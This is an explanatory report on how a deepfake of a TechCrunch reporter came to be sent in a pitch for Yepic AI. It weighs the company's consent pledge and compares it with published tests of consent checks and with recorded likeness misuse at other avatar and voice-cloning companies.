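# Yepic AI and the deepfake of a TechCrunch journalist

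## Yepic AI, its products and its promise on consent

Yepic AI is a small British company that sells software for making videos of talking avatars and for dubbing video into other languages. It said publicly that it would not make deepfakes of people without their consent. In October 2023, a reporter at TechCrunch, a technology news site, received a publicity pitch on the company's behalf with two deepfake videos of the reporter, who had not agreed to them. Judging the episode requires knowing what the promise covered and who was supposed to keep it.

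A deepfake is AI-made video, image or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, whether or not that person consented. *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023), from the news site Axios, uses the word for a video double that an Axios journalist ordered from HeyGen, an avatar company. The journalist agreed to all of it and had the double greet the journalist's parents with words the journalist had never spoken. A consent pledge therefore rules out only deepfakes made without the subject's consent.

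An AI avatar is a synthetic on-screen speaker that says whatever text or audio the user supplies. Many avatars are stock presenters that customers pick from a library. A custom avatar looks like a particular real person and is usually made by filming that person. HeyGen asked the Axios journalist for two minutes of footage talking to a camera and a separate video giving consent. Microsoft, which sells a similar service, asks for at least ten minutes of footage.

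A photo avatar needs no filming session, because the software animates a single uploaded picture. If the picture shows a real person, the result is also a custom avatar in the ordinary sense of the term. Microsoft classifies it as one and requires the person's consent. Yepic AI sold its photo feature under other names, such as "Instant Avatars" and "Talking Photo". The names matter because the company wrote its consent rule for custom avatars.

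AI dubbing translates the speech in a video and alters the speaker's lip movements to match the new language. It normally starts from footage of someone actually speaking, so the dubbed video may still convey what they meant, though in words they didn't say.

### How one photo becomes a talking video

Yepic AI's developer documentation describes how a customer makes a video. The customer first chooses a face, either by giving the identification number of an avatar already in the system or by uploading an image and giving its web address. The customer then types a script and picks a synthetic voice, or supplies a finished recording. After choosing a few settings, such as the frame size and whether the video is public, the customer sends the request, receives a job number, and uses it to collect the finished file. In the documentation's example, an avatar speaks a six-word test sentence in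 a clip 256 pixels square.

These products follow a common process to turn a request into a video file. Picsart's *HeyGen*, a short manual for HeyGen's equivalent tool, describes a text-to-speech program reading the script aloud and the software then animating the face to match. Software of this type works out from the audio what shape the lips should have at each instant, then redraws the mouth and the area around it frame by frame. A single photo contains very little of the detail this requires. If the subject's mouth is closed, there are no teeth to copy, and a frontal portrait does not show the side of the head. The software has to fill in the missing parts using patterns learned from other faces.

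Crude versions look wrong because of that guesswork. In June 2022 Aaron Jones, Yepic AI's co-founder and chief executive, answered questions about the feature on Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. In *Yepic AI*, Jones told one commenter that a single photo was enough. He wrote that a colleague, Ioannis Kazantzidis, was adding automatic head rotation and mouth adjustments so that the software could handle any type of face without the distortion of consumer apps.

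The person in the photo doesn't have to do anything, or even know that the video exists. Requiring filmed footage doesn't prove permission, since a customer could send in old footage of somebody else, but ten minutes of clean, front-facing speech is hard to find for most people. A usable portrait is easier to find, because most people with a job have one online.

### The company and its products

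Sources disagree on when Yepic AI began. According to a speaker biography from the AI Accelerator Institute, Jones co-founded it in 2020. CorpSignals' *Yepic Ai Limited*, which republishes company register data, lists Yepic AI Limited as incorporated on 2 December 2019 under the number 12341882. The dates could both be right if the founders registered the company a few weeks before they started work.

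On the podcast Scouting For Growth, Jones described starting an ethical clothing brand at university, then a company that sold visual search to online shops. He later worked with the team at Founders Factory, a London firm that builds and backs startups, on a project that used generative AI to make and improve product images for retailers. The process required too much data to be practical for a shop. The team moved to video, which led to Yepic AI.

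Yepic AI has stayed small. CorpSignals counts eight employees and one director and classes the firm as a micro company, though it warns that it rounds its numbers. The registered office is in Mildenhall, Suffolk, while business directories place the company in London. Little information is available about its finances, and two startup databases disagree about its funding. Seedtable's *Yepic AI* lists a single round of $429,000, while CyberDB's *Yepic.ai* lists no funding and estimates revenue at $500,000. Neither the funding figure nor the revenue estimate comes from a filing. Early on, Yepic AI also sold customers lifetime access for a one-time payment, at what it calls a financial loss, to help pay for development.

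The main product is Yepic Studio, a web tool in which a customer types a script and gets back a video of an avatar reading it. Yepic AI's product page, *Synthetic Media x Video production*, advertises Studio in 68 languages, Talking Photo for turning customers' own images into avatars, and VidVoice for dubbing recorded video and live calls. Scouting For Growth called VidVoice (as "vidvoice.ai") the flagship product and said it worked inside Zoom. Yepic AI also made ChatGP-Me, which turned a headshot into a talking chatbot running on ChatGPT.

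The business was still trading in 2026. CorpSignals records it as active, with new shares issued in July 2025. In April 2026, Yepic AI's product page *Video Agents Are Here* advertised avatars that converse in real time, alongside the older Studio, which by then supported more than 115 languages. The page also included the line "Animate any photo."

### The consent rule and its reach

Yepic AI stated on a help page about custom avatars that it would not make one without "express permission" and that it required a video of consent. This most naturally means that the person whose face the avatar will have must give permission on camera.

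Such a video shows only that somebody appeared on camera and said they agreed. It is evidence about the avatar only if someone compares the face in the consent video with the face in the source material. *Photo Avatars Content Moderation*, guidance from the rival company Synthesia, explicitly requires that comparison. Neither Yepic AI's developer documentation nor its ethics page specifies whether or how the company compared the two. The subject also consents only once, before the scripts exist, so the video cannot show whether they would have agreed to any particular script. The larger of the plans on sale in April 2026 allowed up to 1,000 minutes of video.

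The rule is also a rule for customers, and the company applies it by accepting or refusing their orders. It does not screen an employee who uses the software directly or an outside publicity agency that asks the employee for a sample, because neither places an order. Readers would fairly assume that a company's public promise about consent covers its own conduct first. But that promise needs an internal procedure, such as a named person who approves demonstration videos, and Yepic AI's public pages do not describe one.

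Yepic AI's terms for lifetime customers include specific rules on conduct but no clause on using other people's faces. Customers may not resell videos or harass staff, and they risk immediate cancellation for bad reviews that harm the brand. These terms are an appendix, so a clause on using other people's faces may be in the main agreement.

No public record shows whether photo avatars went through a consent check. The developer documentation gives some reason to doubt that they did. Its example request has fields for the image, voice, script and frame size, but none for permission or a consent video. A later list of settings, Yepic AI's *Generate Talking Photo in one step*, has no such field either. This evidence is limited, because a check could take place when a customer opens an account or uploads a picture, or after the software has made the video, without appearing in the request. The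 later list has a field for an avatar's number but none for an image address, so the picture must enter the system at an earlier step, when a check could take place.

Yepic AI's *Ethics* claims that all the synthetic media the company produces "undertakes a strict screening process" and that its software is for "private use by trusted clients". The page does not explain what the screening looks for, and it does not use the word consent. It bars the generation of political figures from publicly available images, except for research, and mentions a trial exception for artistic and expressive images. The reference to "trusted clients" is hard to reconcile with the free trial that the company's site offers to anyone. Yepic AI's *A Better Alternative* claims more than 25,000 users. Eight people cannot watch everything that many users make, so any screening of all videos would have to be largely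 automatic. Software that scans a video for nudity or slurs cannot detect whether the person in it agreed to be shown.

The earliest surviving copy of the help page dates from May 2024, seven months after the pitch to TechCrunch, and the copy of the ethics page dates from April 2026. These copies do not show the wording in force in October 2023, which Yepic AI may have tightened or loosened after the bad publicity. The sample entries in the developer documentation are dated from 23 August to 15 September 2023, so the tool that turns a photo and a script into a video was running in the weeks before the pitch.

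### The Jubilee campaign

Yepic AI had used a real person's face in its publicity before. In June 2022, it marked the Platinum Jubilee, Queen Elizabeth II's seventy years on the throne, with "Her #RoyalAIness", an avatar of the Queen that invited people to tea. Product Hunt's *Yepic AI* dates the launch to 2 June. The avatar advertised Instant Avatars, the photo feature, and a forthcoming studio for computer-generated avatars.

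Yepic AI made it by following the steps above almost exactly. Jones told commenters that the Queen was a 3D reconstruction from one image. He said Yepic AI wrote its own animation software, but the voice came from FakeYou, a website that imitates the voices of well-known people. The photo feature was not yet open to subscribers when the company demonstrated it on the Queen, and Jones hoped to release it the following week.

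In Yepic AI's *#RoyalAIness Invites You To Celebrate Platinum Jubilee* (2022), Jones recalled that the idea arose when the team was discussing influencers who might help with the launch and someone joked that the Queen was the biggest of them. The team then started work on it. Neither the announcement nor the makers' comments on Product Hunt mention asking the Queen or Buckingham Palace. Someone may still have asked, though a company with the Palace's approval would probably have mentioned it. Jones held a British Empire Medal from the Queen's Birthday Honours.

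The consent rule would have covered the avatar of the Queen if "custom avatar" means any avatar of a particular real person. The company would then have needed her express permission and a video of her giving it. If the term means only the product that Yepic AI sold under that name, an avatar made from a single photo could fall outside the rule. It is unclear whether the rule on political figures would have applied, since a constitutional monarch is a head of state but stays out of politics. The earliest surviving copy of the help page dates from almost two years after the campaign, so one can say only how the later wording would apply.

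The broad reading is better. People have the same interest in their own face whether the software needs one picture or ten minutes of film, and a rule that exempted the easier method would protect people least where they are most exposed. The campaign was an obvious and affectionate joke, and few people who received a tea invitation from "Her #RoyalAIness" can have believed that the Queen had recorded it. That answers a charge of deception, but the company's rule was about permission. The company also let anyone use the avatar to make an invitation on its site, and Jones's colleague Fergie Miller spent much of the Product Hunt thread encouraging commenters to do so. The announcement also bears a second date, February 2024, so Yepic AI either left it online or published it again after the TechCrunch episode.

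## The videos sent to the reporter and the company's response

The Verge, a technology news site, published a two-paragraph note on 11 October 2023, *How to make a bad first impression*, summarising TechCrunch's own report. According to the note, the pitch for Yepic AI contained two deepfakes of the TechCrunch reporter who received it, and the reporter had not agreed to them.

The company's chief executive reportedly replied that neither he nor his team had made the video. He said "our PR team" had confirmed it was "created specifically for the journalist to generate awareness" of Yepic AI's technology.

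The Verge did not report what the reporter appears to say in the videos, which product generated them, or what picture or footage their maker used. The product would matter under the rule on the company's help page, because that rule covers only custom avatars. As The Verge describes it, the company's promise covers every deepfake of a person who has not agreed. On that wording, the videos broke the promise whichever product was used, unless Yepic AI can fairly say that it did not make them.

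The chief executive spoke of one video, while The Verge counted two. He distinguished "his team" from "our PR team" but did not identify the PR team. Because the company is so small, the PR team is more likely to be an outside agency than an in-house department, but that is a guess. He said that the PR team had confirmed what the video was for, but did not say that it had made the video. He did rule out an accident, since somebody created the video for this particular journalist. In the one sentence that The Verge quotes, he neither claimed that the reporter had agreed nor apologised, though he may have done either elsewhere.

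His statement defends the company on the grounds that the PR team was responsible and that the video was a demonstration for the person in it. People also defend deepfakes in general by pointing out that the source material was already public. No usable source attributes that argument to Yepic AI, but it deserves an answer because it would excuse so many deepfakes.

### Blaming the PR team

Publicists sometimes act without telling their clients. In July 2026 Maggie Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the technology site Futurism, received an email from a publicist called June Barton, who offered to put her in touch with the founder of RiseGuide, a wellness app. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* that Barton did not exist. Her profile picture carried the watermark of a website that generates faces of imaginary people, and her supposed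 firm's web address redirected to Movchan Agency, a British PR company.

The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 names in its emails to reporters were invented, according to *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026), an article from PRSA, the American trade body for publicists. RiseGuide's founder said he had not known. A representative of Joi AI, which sells AI-generated romantic partners, said the same, and so did the head of a third client, Gradient Labs, in Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026). Some of the fake publicists' pitches led to press coverage, and a client who sees only the coverage cannot tell that an invented person obtained it.

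Yepic AI's chief executive could therefore have been telling the truth when he said that his team had no part in the video in the TechCrunch pitch. But whoever made it presumably used Yepic AI's software, because the video was supposed to show off the company's technology. Movchan's clients, by contrast, had not supplied the faces that the agency used for its invented publicists.

That person needed access to Yepic AI's software. If they used an ordinary customer account, either the company had no consent check for customers or the check failed. If they had a special account for demonstrations, the company had given an outsider a way around its own rule. If an employee ran the software for them, the chief executive was wrong about his team. In each case the company had some control over what happened, which RiseGuide did not have over June Barton. Yepic AI was also in a better position than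 RiseGuide to investigate, because its system gives each video request a number and its records may well have shown which account made the request. No available source reports whether anyone checked.

The clients also reacted differently from Yepic AI. RiseGuide's founder said his company would have been "naturally against" the practice, and Joi AI's representative said it went against the firm's standards. In the sentence The Verge quotes, Yepic AI's chief executive explained the video's purpose and called the technology "incredible".

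A company's first explanation also deserves some caution. Movchan told Futurism that her agency had problems with its email reputation "a few months ago" and bought ready-made email domains as a temporary fix. The addresses came with names and pictures, and already had a sending history, so spam filters would let their messages through. But Tech.eu reported that journalists who searched their inboxes found such pitches from 2025. The freelance journalist Ellen Chang found dozens, including one from October of that year proposing a meeting in Los Angeles about a conference held in Las Vegas. No comparable evidence contradicts Yepic AI's account, but only the chief executive and the PR team vouch for it.

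Even if the account is accurate, it does not settle who had to keep the promise. RiseGuide's founder told Harrison Dupré that the agency was there to "represent our brand", as publicists are for any company that hires them. A company that promises the public it will ask for consent has to pass that rule on to the people who speak for it. Whether Yepic AI would be legally liable for a publicist's act is a separate question. The PR team's involvement is a fair answer to the charge that the chief executive knowingly broke his word, but a weak one to the charge that the company failed to keep its promise.

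### A demonstration for its subject

A technology reporter has good reason to doubt a press release about realistic avatars, and a video of the reporter's own face removes that doubt in seconds. The reporter is also the viewer least likely to be deceived, since people generally know what they have and haven't said. If nobody else watched the videos, it is hard to see who could have been misled.

The technique also has legitimate uses. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), a voluntary framework published eight months before the pitch, lists techniques that can be used either responsibly or to cause harm. One of them is showing a specific person saying things they did not say. By that standard, the objection to the pitch has to be about how the technique was used.

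The argument from privacy holds only if the videos stayed private. The chief executive said whom the video was for, but not who had seen it. Whoever made it had a copy and could easily have forwarded it, so the reporter could not know where else it had gone. The company had also promised to ask first, and making a video without asking broke that promise even if the video was harmless.

Yepic AI's publicists could have asked the reporter for permission at little expense. A month before the pitch, the Axios journalist had tried the same kind of technology at HeyGen with full consent. HeyGen charged a flat $199 to set up a personal avatar and about $3 per minute of video, and it made a simpler avatar from a photo for free. The publicists could have offered the reporter a similar test, or sent a video of the chief executive speaking a language he doesn't know. Either would have demonstrated the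 software, but without the surprise, which depended on not asking the reporter first.

Asking for consent also gives the subject a chance to raise questions before a video is made. Even the Axios journalist wondered who would own the rights to the avatar, and disliked the idea of employers making videos of employees saying whatever the company wants. The TechCrunch reporter could raise such questions only after the videos existed.

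Journalists had particular reason to object to being deepfaked that autumn. *News Anchors Targeted By Deepfake Scammers On Facebook* (Barron's, 2023) described doctored clips in which CNN's Wolf Blitzer appeared to sell a diabetes drug and Gayle King of CBS seemed to endorse weight-loss products. Other clips used presenters from Fox News, the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC. In October, the same month The Verge reported the pitch, King told her Instagram followers that she had never heard of the product. These adverts relied on viewers' trust in familiar journalists. The pitch to TechCrunch was not a scam, but it showed a working journalist that a stranger could make a video of them saying things they had never said, without their permission.

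A deepfake made as a public warning is easier to excuse. In March 2024 the Arizona Agenda, a newsletter on state politics, published a fake video of Kari Lake, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, in which she appeared to recommend the newsletter. According to the AI Incident Database's *The Arizona Agenda Produced a Deepfake of Kari Lake*, the newsletter seemingly wanted to warn readers about the danger of deepfakes in the coming election. It apparently did not seek Lake's consent, and her campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter.

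The Arizona Agenda newsletter had a better reason for making its deepfake than Yepic AI did. Voters had an interest in knowing how convincing a fake candidate could look, and a Senate candidate has to accept more public comment than a reporter does. The video was apparently convincing. A Washington Post article linked from the AI Incident Database reported that it at first fooled even Hank Stephenson, the journalist whom the database names as one of the people behind it. But Yepic AI's choice of audience was better, because the publicists sent their video to a reporter, while the Arizona Agenda showed its video to the public, where a clip can lose its context as people share it.

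Both videos also promoted the organisation behind them. The fake Lake urged people to subscribe, and the fake reporter was meant to "generate awareness". That does not make either video a fraud, but it weakens the claim that they were made for the viewer's benefit. Lake's campaign objected even though the newsletter presented its video as a warning, so an educational purpose does not replace the subject's agreement. Yepic AI's position was harder to defend because its own stated policy was to ask first.

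### Pictures that were already public

Reporters publish their portraits, appear on panels and record interviews. If the maker of the videos used such material, one could argue that they took nothing private, because anyone could already see the reporter's face and people who put their faces online accept that strangers will look at them.

But making a portrait talk is different from looking at it. The video contains words the person never said and movements the camera never recorded, so none of that was already public. People who publish a photo let others see what they look like, and it would be strange to treat that as permission to decide what they say.

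The argument would also weaken any consent pledge, because so many portraits are online that exempting public pictures would leave hardly anyone protected except people who keep their faces off the internet.

Yepic AI's ethics page restricts the use of public images of political figures, so the company does not always treat public availability as permission. It probably reasons that a politician who wants an avatar will supply footage, while somebody working from press photos is unlikely to have permission. That reasoning applies equally well to reporters. But the page mentions only political figures, and a customer could conclude that public pictures of anyone else are allowed.

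The public-source argument is most persuasive for satire and criticism, because politicians could block jokes about themselves if satirists needed their consent. A pitch that uses a reporter's face to sell software doesn't comment on the reporter, so this justification doesn't apply. Yepic AI's ethics page does, however, make an exception for something close to satire.

### The ethics page and its exception

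On that page, Yepic AI writes that it stands "firmly against misinformation" but recognises the artistic potential of AI-generated characters and satire. It is therefore "piloting an exception" for AI-generated images for "artistic and expressive purposes". It reserves the right to change this at any time.

The page does not state the rule to which this is an exception. The previous sentence concerns misinformation, so the exception may mean only that the company will not treat an obvious joke as a lie, or it may mean that artists can use a real person's face without asking. The page does not mention consent, so readers cannot tell which the company intends. In May 2024, the help page still required express permission for custom avatars. That requirement conflicts with the exception only if the exception covers the use of faces, and neither page states which rule would then apply to an artist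 who wants an avatar of a real person.

The exception's wording is loose in other ways too. Almost any video of a person talking is expressive, and the exception refers to "images", though the company sells video. The trial has no stated end date. The company can change the exception at any time, so neither a customer nor a person whose face appears in a video can rely on it.

Reachout, another avatar company, promises on its page *Responsible use of Synthetic Media* never to "re-enact someone without their explicit consent", and it applies this to politicians and celebrities even for satire. The rule shuts out satirists whose targets would never agree, and having the rule doesn't prove that the company follows it. But anyone who finds an unauthorised video of themselves made with Reachout's software can point to the promise the company broke. Yepic AI's wording would let the company answer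 that the video was expressive.

The exception would not cover the pitch to TechCrunch, even if read generously. The chief executive described the video as a way to make people aware of a product, which is marketing. Yepic AI's ethics page lists "personalised marketing" as a use of its software, separately from anything it calls artistic. The exception may also be newer than the pitch, though no available source shows that the episode led the company to write it.

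### How far one case goes

One case shows that a promise never to do something has been broken, but not how often. No published data show how many of Yepic AI's users have made videos of real people or how many of those people agreed. The pitch may have been a single lapse by an overeager publicist. It also does not prove that a consent check in the product failed, because nobody has published how whoever made the videos got access to the software.

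The lack of other reported cases is weak evidence that there were none. This case became public because the sender delivered the videos to the person they showed, who worked for a news site. Movchan's invented publicists were exposed in much the same way, when the agency emailed a reporter who looked closely at a profile picture. If a customer animated someone's portrait and sent the video to other people, the person shown might never find out. To measure how well consent checks work, people have to deliberately try to get past them.

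## Tests and recorded misuse at other avatar and voice companies

Yepic AI's rivals make very similar promises. Outsiders have tried to get past the safeguards at several of them, and reporters have traced some of the fakes that victims found online. This evidence covers many more products and people than Yepic AI's pitch to TechCrunch, although much of it concerns cloned voices rather than avatars.

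### What the rivals promise

In Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024), its head of policy, Alexandru Voica, promises that the company will "never create a clone of someone without their consent". He also describes a rule, which he traces to the company's founding in 2017, that Synthesia reviews each video before generating it and refuses any whose script breaks its content policy.

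The consent rule covers whose face an avatar may have. Reviewers check the avatar's script against Synthesia's policy, but a script can comply with that policy and still be something the person would never have agreed to say.

In *How does Synthesia moderate content?*, on the company's help site, Farley tells customers that their thousandth video goes through the same process as their first. Software handles the volume, people review the harder cases, and customers can appeal. Partnership on AI's case study *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* names consent, control and collaboration as the company's principles. Synthesia submitted the study, so it is better evidence of what the company intends than of what it does.

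In the summer of 2024 Synthesia had two outside specialists spend a month attacking its review system. One had been an analyst at the US National Security Agency and the other had worked on influence operations for the US Air Force. By Synthesia's account, the system stopped their polarising news-style videos and their pitches for dubious cryptocurrencies, but a human moderator approved one video with false claims about COVID-19 after the software had flagged it. The specialists then tried harder to exploit the same weakness, and no more of their videos got through.

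Synthesia did not publish the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. The reported results cover what avatars said, but not any attempt to make an avatar of someone who had not agreed, which the company's consent promise forbids.

D-ID, a company that animates still photos, also has an ethics pledge. In *How We Got To Our Ethics Pledge*, D-ID admits that a startup under pressure to grow fast finds it unnatural to limit itself. It also found consent harder to settle for faces than for voices. One of its early successes was the technology behind Deep Nostalgia, a feature on the family-history site MyHeritage that animates pictures of dead relatives. The dead cannot consent, but D-ID decided that the benefit to families outweighed this problem. Many people would agree, but D-ID was deciding for itself when it could do without consent, and it had a product to sell.

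### Promises and consent checks

A consent check is a step in the product that must confirm a person's permission before the software will reproduce their face or voice. It takes engineering time and staff and probably loses the company some sales, whereas publishing a promise takes almost no effort or money.

LOVO, a Californian company, requires users in its terms to hold written permission from every identifiable person whose voice they clone. But according to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, the company did not seem to verify that users had it. Users uploaded a recording and ticked a box to claim they had the right to use the voice.

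The box reminds honest users to ask permission and gives the company grounds to close the account of someone who lied. But it does very little to protect the person whose voice is in the recording, because anyone willing to clone a stranger's voice for fraud would also lie about having permission.

HeyGen describes a much more demanding procedure. In October 2024 it told the blog Boing Boing that it required live video consent and a changing spoken passcode, and that people reviewed every avatar verification. If the company issues a new passcode each time, old footage of the person won't contain it. This is the company's own description, and finding out whether such a procedure works requires testing it.

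### Tests of voice-cloning products

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* describes the design. The testers tried to clone a staff member's voice from existing recordings, read each company's privacy policy, and sent the companies questions, which not all of them answered. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported what each product required:

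| Product | Consent step | Cost of a clone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box | $5 | No meaningful barrier |
| Speechify | Tick a box | Free | No meaningful barrier |
| PlayHT | Tick a box | Free | No meaningful barrier |
| LOVO | Tick a box | Free | No meaningful barrier |
| Resemble AI | Record audio live | $1 | Testers got past it easily |
| Descript | Record a set consent statement | Free | Somewhat effective |

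NBC Miami counted five products with weak safeguards, one more than Consumer Reports. The additional one was Resemble AI, which had a technical check that failed. Its spokesperson told NBC News that the company had "robust safeguards". For a victim, a failed check is little different from no check, but Resemble AI at least had a check it could repair.

The testers used a single ordinary voice, and products may treat famous voices differently. In an earlier test reported by Michigan Public (2024), a British-American nonprofit tried six voice tools on eight politicians. ElevenLabs blocked the voices of the five from the United States and Britain but produced those of the three from continental Europe. A block on particular people protects only those the company has thought to include, and would be unlikely to cover a technology reporter.

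Speechify has since been tested a second time. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sent regulators a complaint prepared by law students at UCLA. According to the group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), the testers tried to clone the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed their voice, and found no working safeguard for either. Speechify asked users to read a set script aloud, but this did not work as a check, and the only other consent step was a box to tick. The testers also had voices on the service read scripts based on known scams, including a call from a grandchild who needs bail money, and Speechify blocked none of them.

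The finding matches the earlier one, though the group wants regulators to act against Speechify and its sample was only two voices. Speechify had sixteen months after the Consumer Reports test to fix the problem.

### The test of Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora had a stronger check than any of the four voice products that relied on a checkbox. The app, released in September 2025, let users put themselves and their friends into generated videos. It first scanned the user's face and ran a liveness check, meant to confirm that a real person was in front of the camera. OpenAI promised users control of their likeness "end-to-end". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* added that users could withdraw permission at any time and see every video that included them, including other people's drafts.

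Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it got past Sora's safeguards within 24 hours. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME's *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* that the company's researchers impersonated well-known people, including chief executives and entertainers, and succeeded with every likeness they tried. The article does not give the number of likenesses. Reality Defender had good commercial reasons to publicise a success, because it gains customers when other firms' safeguards look weak and, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, is a partner of ElevenLabs.

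OpenAI did not deny the result, but replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system for the purpose and that the company was continually strengthening Sora. Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, said that any smart 10th grader could work out which tools to use. Neither side published enough to settle the disagreement, which matters because a check that only specialists can defeat would still stop most people who wanted to misuse somebody's face.

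Nobody can repeat the test on the Sora app today. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* records that the company closed the app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer products, and the closure is not evidence that the consent check failed.

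Test results also go out of date when a company changes its rules. Columbia University's Tow Center tried several image and video tools on public figures. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest, but after a new release it made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Taylor Swift and others. Google seems to have relaxed its policy, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*.

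### Voluntary promises to the White House

The broadest study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers a different set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and watermarks. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

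The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%.

A company that kept a commitment but published nothing about it scored zero, so these figures do not mean that the companies broke about half their promises. A company could also score a point for a commitment while undermining it. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Under similar scoring, a help page like Yepic AI's could earn the company a point for consent even while its publicists were sending a reporter an unauthorised deepfake.

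None of the sixteen companies specialized in avatars, and none of the commitments covered consent to use a person's likeness. The closest commitment was on watermarks and other ways to show where a picture or recording came from. The eight companies that make images or audio averaged 84% on it, the highest average for any commitment. Many of them already followed a common industry standard, which gave them something specific to do and to cite as evidence. The researchers struggled to define success for vaguer commitments, such as "advancing privacy".

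Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify both its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. Yepic AI's rule was reasonably specific about its goal, since it named express permission and a video of consent, but it gave the public no way to check that the company had obtained either.

### People who found themselves cloned

Olga Loiek, a 20-year-old Ukrainian student at the University of Pennsylvania, discovered in December 2023 that a woman with her face and voice was speaking Mandarin, a language Loiek doesn't know, on Chinese social media. In one video the double, called Natasha, stood in front of a picture of the Kremlin and praised Russia and Vladimir Putin. According to The Washington Post's *AI hustlers stole women's faces to put in ads* (2024), nearly 5,000 videos had spread by the time she found out.

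The Post linked HeyGen to some of those videos, based on a recording of direct messages that Loiek shared with it. HeyGen did not respond to the Post's request for comment. That March, Voica (2024), Synthesia's policy head, claimed in *Gen AI apps are cloning your likeness without consent* that the platform behind the videos had no measures against unauthorised cloning. He did not name the platform, and he works for a competitor. If he meant HeyGen, the claim is hard to reconcile with the experience of the Axios journalist who had to send HeyGen a consent video in September 2023. The scammers may have got past that step, or used a feature that lacked it.

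The same Post article describes two American women whose faces appeared in advertisements. Michel Janse, who posts about travel and wedding planning, learned on her honeymoon that a YouTube commercial showed her promoting erectile dysfunction supplements. Scammers had apparently altered a video in which she talked about her divorce. Carrie Williams, a human resources executive from North Carolina, had posted a video of advice to her teenage son while she was facing kidney and liver failure. Somebody dubbed it with an adult film actress's voice and used it to sell a sexual enhancement technique.

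Janse's management company got YouTube to remove her advertisement quickly. Williams gave up looking for hers and saw it only when the Post found it months later. YouTube suspended the advertiser's account after the Post asked about it.

The Post named HeyGen and ElevenLabs as examples of companies whose tools make such fakes possible, but it did not establish which tools produced the deepfakes of Janse and Williams. The AI Incident Database's *Michel Janse* attributes them to tools from both companies. The Post's narrower account is safer to rely on, and it leaves open whether any company's consent check failed in those two cases.

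In October 2024, Boing Boing reported that a fake advertisement used the face of HeyGen's chief executive in what looked like a ChatGPT tutorial but led viewers to software that steals cryptocurrency. The blog said somebody had made the clone on HeyGen's site, where an avatar of him was on display. HeyGen denied that the video came from its platform, said it had reported the video to YouTube, and removed some avatars from its public library as a precaution.

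Either account would show a limit to what one company's consent pledge can do. If the blog was right, the chief executive had agreed to have an avatar but not to the script that a criminal gave it, and HeyGen's content review missed the fraud. If HeyGen was right, the scammers used another company's product, so HeyGen's consent check could not have protected him.

SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) summarises a Guardian report about Emily Schuman, a lifestyle blogger with more than 500,000 Instagram followers. In 2026, fake versions of her promoted a weight-loss drug, a cosmetics brand and a blood-testing company. Her followers noticed before she did. She and her manager needed weeks to get Meta to remove the drug advertisement, and the cosmetics advertisement was still running when the Guardian published. The summary does not name the software used to make the fakes.

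Reporters Without Borders (2026) found that deepfakes had targeted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries between December 2023 and December 2025, and said these were only the visible part of the phenomenon. Resemble AI, whose own check failed in the Consumer Reports test, reviewed 1,760 news reports from the first half of 2026. It counted 821 deepfake attacks with at least 15,736 victims, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*.

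Both counts are minimums, because they include only fakes that somebody noticed and made public. Calculating the rate of misuse would also require the number of clones that people make with permission, which companies would have to supply. The tests show that a stranger could have cloned a voice on Speechify, but not how many strangers did.

### Customers who evade a rule and companies that break it

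As far as anyone has shown, the people who cloned Loiek were acting for themselves. HeyGen may deserve blame for a weak check, and the remedy would be a better one. In the TechCrunch pitch, however, somebody made the videos on Yepic AI's behalf, so a stronger check on customers might not have helped.

Some other companies have faced complaints closer to Yepic AI's situation. Two voice actors sued LOVO, alleging that their voices had been used without permission. If LOVO itself was responsible, it had not obtained the written consent that it demanded from its customers. The lawsuit was still pending when Proof News reported it. Linky AI, a companion app with more than 10 million downloads, advertises digital girlfriends that look like "a friend, colleague, or ex", according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*.

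Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America and Reality Defender all tested the products as users. A company could pass all their tests and still let a publicist generate a reporter's face for a pitch. To find that weakness, an auditor would need to know which employees and agencies can skip the consent step, and who approves the company's publicity. D-ID made a related point when it described writing its pledge. It concluded that marketing and sales staff, as well as engineers, had to support the rules, or the company risked "making a promise you can't live up to".

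## What the law adds to a consent pledge

People who appear in a deepfake usually have no contract with the company whose software made it. If the company broke a consent pledge, they can complain and publicise what happened, but they can insist on a remedy only if the law provides one.

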